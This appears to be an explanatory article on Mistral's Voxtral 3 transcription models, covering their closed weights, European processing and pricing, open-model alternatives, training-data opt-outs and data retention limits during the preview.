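Keeping the processing in Europe probably adds 10% to the price. Mistral's *Regional inference* sets that surcharge for tokens, but KIberblick pointed out that it doesn't mention audio billed by the minute. In August, OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, listed version 2 in Europe at $0.000055 a second, or $0.0033 a minute, which is 10% above the normal price. If the same surcharge applies to version 3, 1,000 hours will cost $264 with Small and $528 for live transcription. Deepgram, a rival, charges the same price in every region, according to its *Regional endpoints*.

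### A preview with nothing to download

Customers use the models through Mistral's API, which lets their software send audio and receive text. Mistral has not released the weights, the files of learned numbers needed to run the models independently.

Voxtral 3 is the first Voxtral generation with no open model, as Le Recul notes. Mistral released both 2025 Voxtral chat models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, including commercially. It released Voxtral Realtime under the same licence in February. Mistral offered Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 only through its API, so Bartlett's statement that every Voxtral before version 3 had been available to download is not quite right.

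Little has changed for recordings since February, because the new model is closed, like the one it replaced. Live transcription is worse off, because Mistral has followed a downloadable model with a closed one.

Closed models also leave customers dependent on Mistral's timetable. Mistral's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026) lists that model as deprecated from 31 October, 11 days after version 3 launched, and directs new projects to Mini 3. Deprecation usually comes before a shutdown, and customers have no copy of the old model to run themselves. Anyone who has downloaded Voxtral Realtime can keep running it on their own hardware.

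### How a closed model can run on a customer's own servers

In October, Mistral advertised Voxtral 3 as available "for self-deployment on your own infrastructure", but customers have to arrange this with its sales team, according to KIberblick and Le Recul. Mistral can supply the files to one company under contract without publishing them for download, so the price and permitted uses depend on that contract.

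Most of Mistral's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to the company's August 2026 announcement, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*.

The choice between Small and Mini matters much more when running the model on your own hardware than when using the API. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Mini's 4 billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. If Small kept all 119 billion parameters of its text model, it would need about 238 gigabytes and therefore several data-centre processors. A small clinic could run Mini on its own premises, but probably not Small.

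### What outsiders lose, and what Mistral gains

Without the weights, researchers can't examine how version 3 works. They also can't run the whole silenced-number test by Lebryk and colleagues through a service that returns only text, because part of the test needs the model's probabilities.

Outsiders also can't fine-tune the model (train it further on their own recordings). A hospital with 200 hours of corrected dictation could fine-tune the 2025 Voxtral Small on it. With version 3, the hospital can only supply a list of terms, which can't adapt the model to a regional accent or the sound of a particular radio channel.

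Developers also have to negotiate a contract before building Voxtral Transcribe 3 into a device that works offline. Mistral promoted Voxtral Realtime for devices that process speech locally, which suits a ship or a courtroom with no reliable connection.

Mistral probably benefits commercially from keeping version 3's weights closed, because no outside host can undercut its price. Any host may sell an open model, and DeepInfra has charged $0.003 a minute for the 2025 Voxtral Small, while Mistral listed the same model at $0.004 plus a fee for text. Closed weights also let Mistral correct or replace a preview model at any time, whereas it can't recall files that people have already downloaded.

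The decision not to publish the weights at launch fits poorly with what Mistral argued in its August announcement, ten weeks earlier: that open weights let customers inspect a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. Mistral may still publish version 3 after the preview, and its December account of the training method and its open-source scoring program are at least partial disclosure.

### Open models to run instead

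Bartlett suggests two downloadable speech recognition models in place of Voxtral 3. Mistral's previous live model is a third option.

| Model | Developer | Languages | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Alibaba | 30, plus 22 Chinese dialects | 2 billion parameters, 4.7 GB | Apache 2.0 |
| Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC | IBM | English, French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese | 470 million parameters, under 1 GB | Apache 2.0 |
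| Voxtral Realtime | Mistral | 13 | 4.4 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |

IBM also publishes an English-only "NC" version of Granite whose license forbids commercial use, so a company should check which version it downloads. Judging by file size, either of Bartlett's suggestions fits easily on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

None of the three supports nearly as many languages as Voxtral's 53. Whisper large-v3 covers at least 45 of them, but much less accurately. Choosing a model to run on one's own machine is therefore harder for someone who needs accurate Telugu or Estonian transcription than for someone who needs French.

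Saving money is rarely a good reason to run a model on your own hardware. KIberblick calculates that a team with ten one-hour meetings a week would pay Mistral about ten dollars a month, less than an hour of a technician's time would cost. The better reasons are control over the audio, offline use and the freedom to adapt the model.

### Where Mistral processes the audio

Customers have to select European processing, although Mistral described its service in October as an "EU-hosted API". Mistral doesn't commit to any location for requests sent to its default endpoint (the address that receives them). A separate EU endpoint keeps processing in data centres in the European Union and EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Developers select it by setting `server="eu"`.

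Mistral's help page *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?* appears to contradict this, because it gives the European Union as the default location. Both statements can be true if the help page is about storage and the other is about processing. A Paris clinic using the default endpoint could then have its calls transcribed on another continent and the retained copies stored in Europe.

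Even with the EU endpoint, Mistral may handle account details, billing and usage statistics outside the region, and it allows limited transfers to subcontractors there. The endpoint serves only the models installed on it. Le Recul reports that Voxtral 3 is available on European, American and global endpoints, and a developer can check whether the EU endpoint has it by requesting that endpoint's list of models.

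Mistral's regional endpoints don't support its Batch feature, which processes many files as one job, or its Files API, which stores uploads. A company that wanted to keep 1,000 hours of interviews in Europe would have to send the recordings one request at a time.

### Whether Mistral trains on it

In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Mistral promised not to train its models on data from the paid version of its API. It removed that promise on 28 July 2026, according to *AI Model Training on Free-Tier User Inputs and Outputs*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas notes that the new policy doesn't state that Mistral now trains on this data.

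Mistral's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, which gives its current position, says the company may train on what customers of the free API mode send and receive unless they opt out. Pay-as-you-go customers "have the right to opt out at any time", but it doesn't say whether they are opted out by default. In July, Mistral still described customers on its Scale plan as opted out by default. It makes sense for a paying customer to check the setting in the admin console before sending the first recording, since opting out later may not remove what a model has already learned.

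### How long Mistral keeps it

Under its 2025 privacy policy, Mistral keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days to monitor abuse. If a clinic sends in a patient's call on 3 March, Mistral can hold both the recording and the transcript until 2 April. After version 3 launched, KIberblick reported the same retention period. Le Recul warned in October that processing a conversation in Europe doesn't determine how long Mistral keeps it.

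That policy excludes personal data that a business processes for its work. For that data, the business is legally responsible and Mistral acts on its behalf under a data processing agreement. A clinic should confirm the 30 days in that agreement and, as KIberblick advises, get consent from everyone on the recording.

Mistral offers an exception called zero data retention, under which it stores inputs and outputs only long enough to produce the result. Customers have to apply and give a reason, and Mistral may refuse. The arrangement covers the transcription endpoint, as KIberblick reported, but it excludes every model in public preview, according to Mistral's *Zero data retention*. Even approved customers therefore can't use it with version 3 until Mistral removes the preview label. It also excludes batch jobs and files uploaded through the Files API, whatever the model.

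In October, Mistral promised that organizations could control "whether conversations are retained". During the preview, this is true for private installations but not for the API. An API customer who moves from version 2 to version 3 could lose zero data retention, which can cover version 2 but not the version 3 preview. Mistral's advice to start new projects on Mini 3 therefore doesn't suit a law firm or clinic that has promised its clients immediate deletion. Such a customer could stay on version 2 while Mistral still runs it, negotiate a private installation, or use one of the open models on its own hardware.
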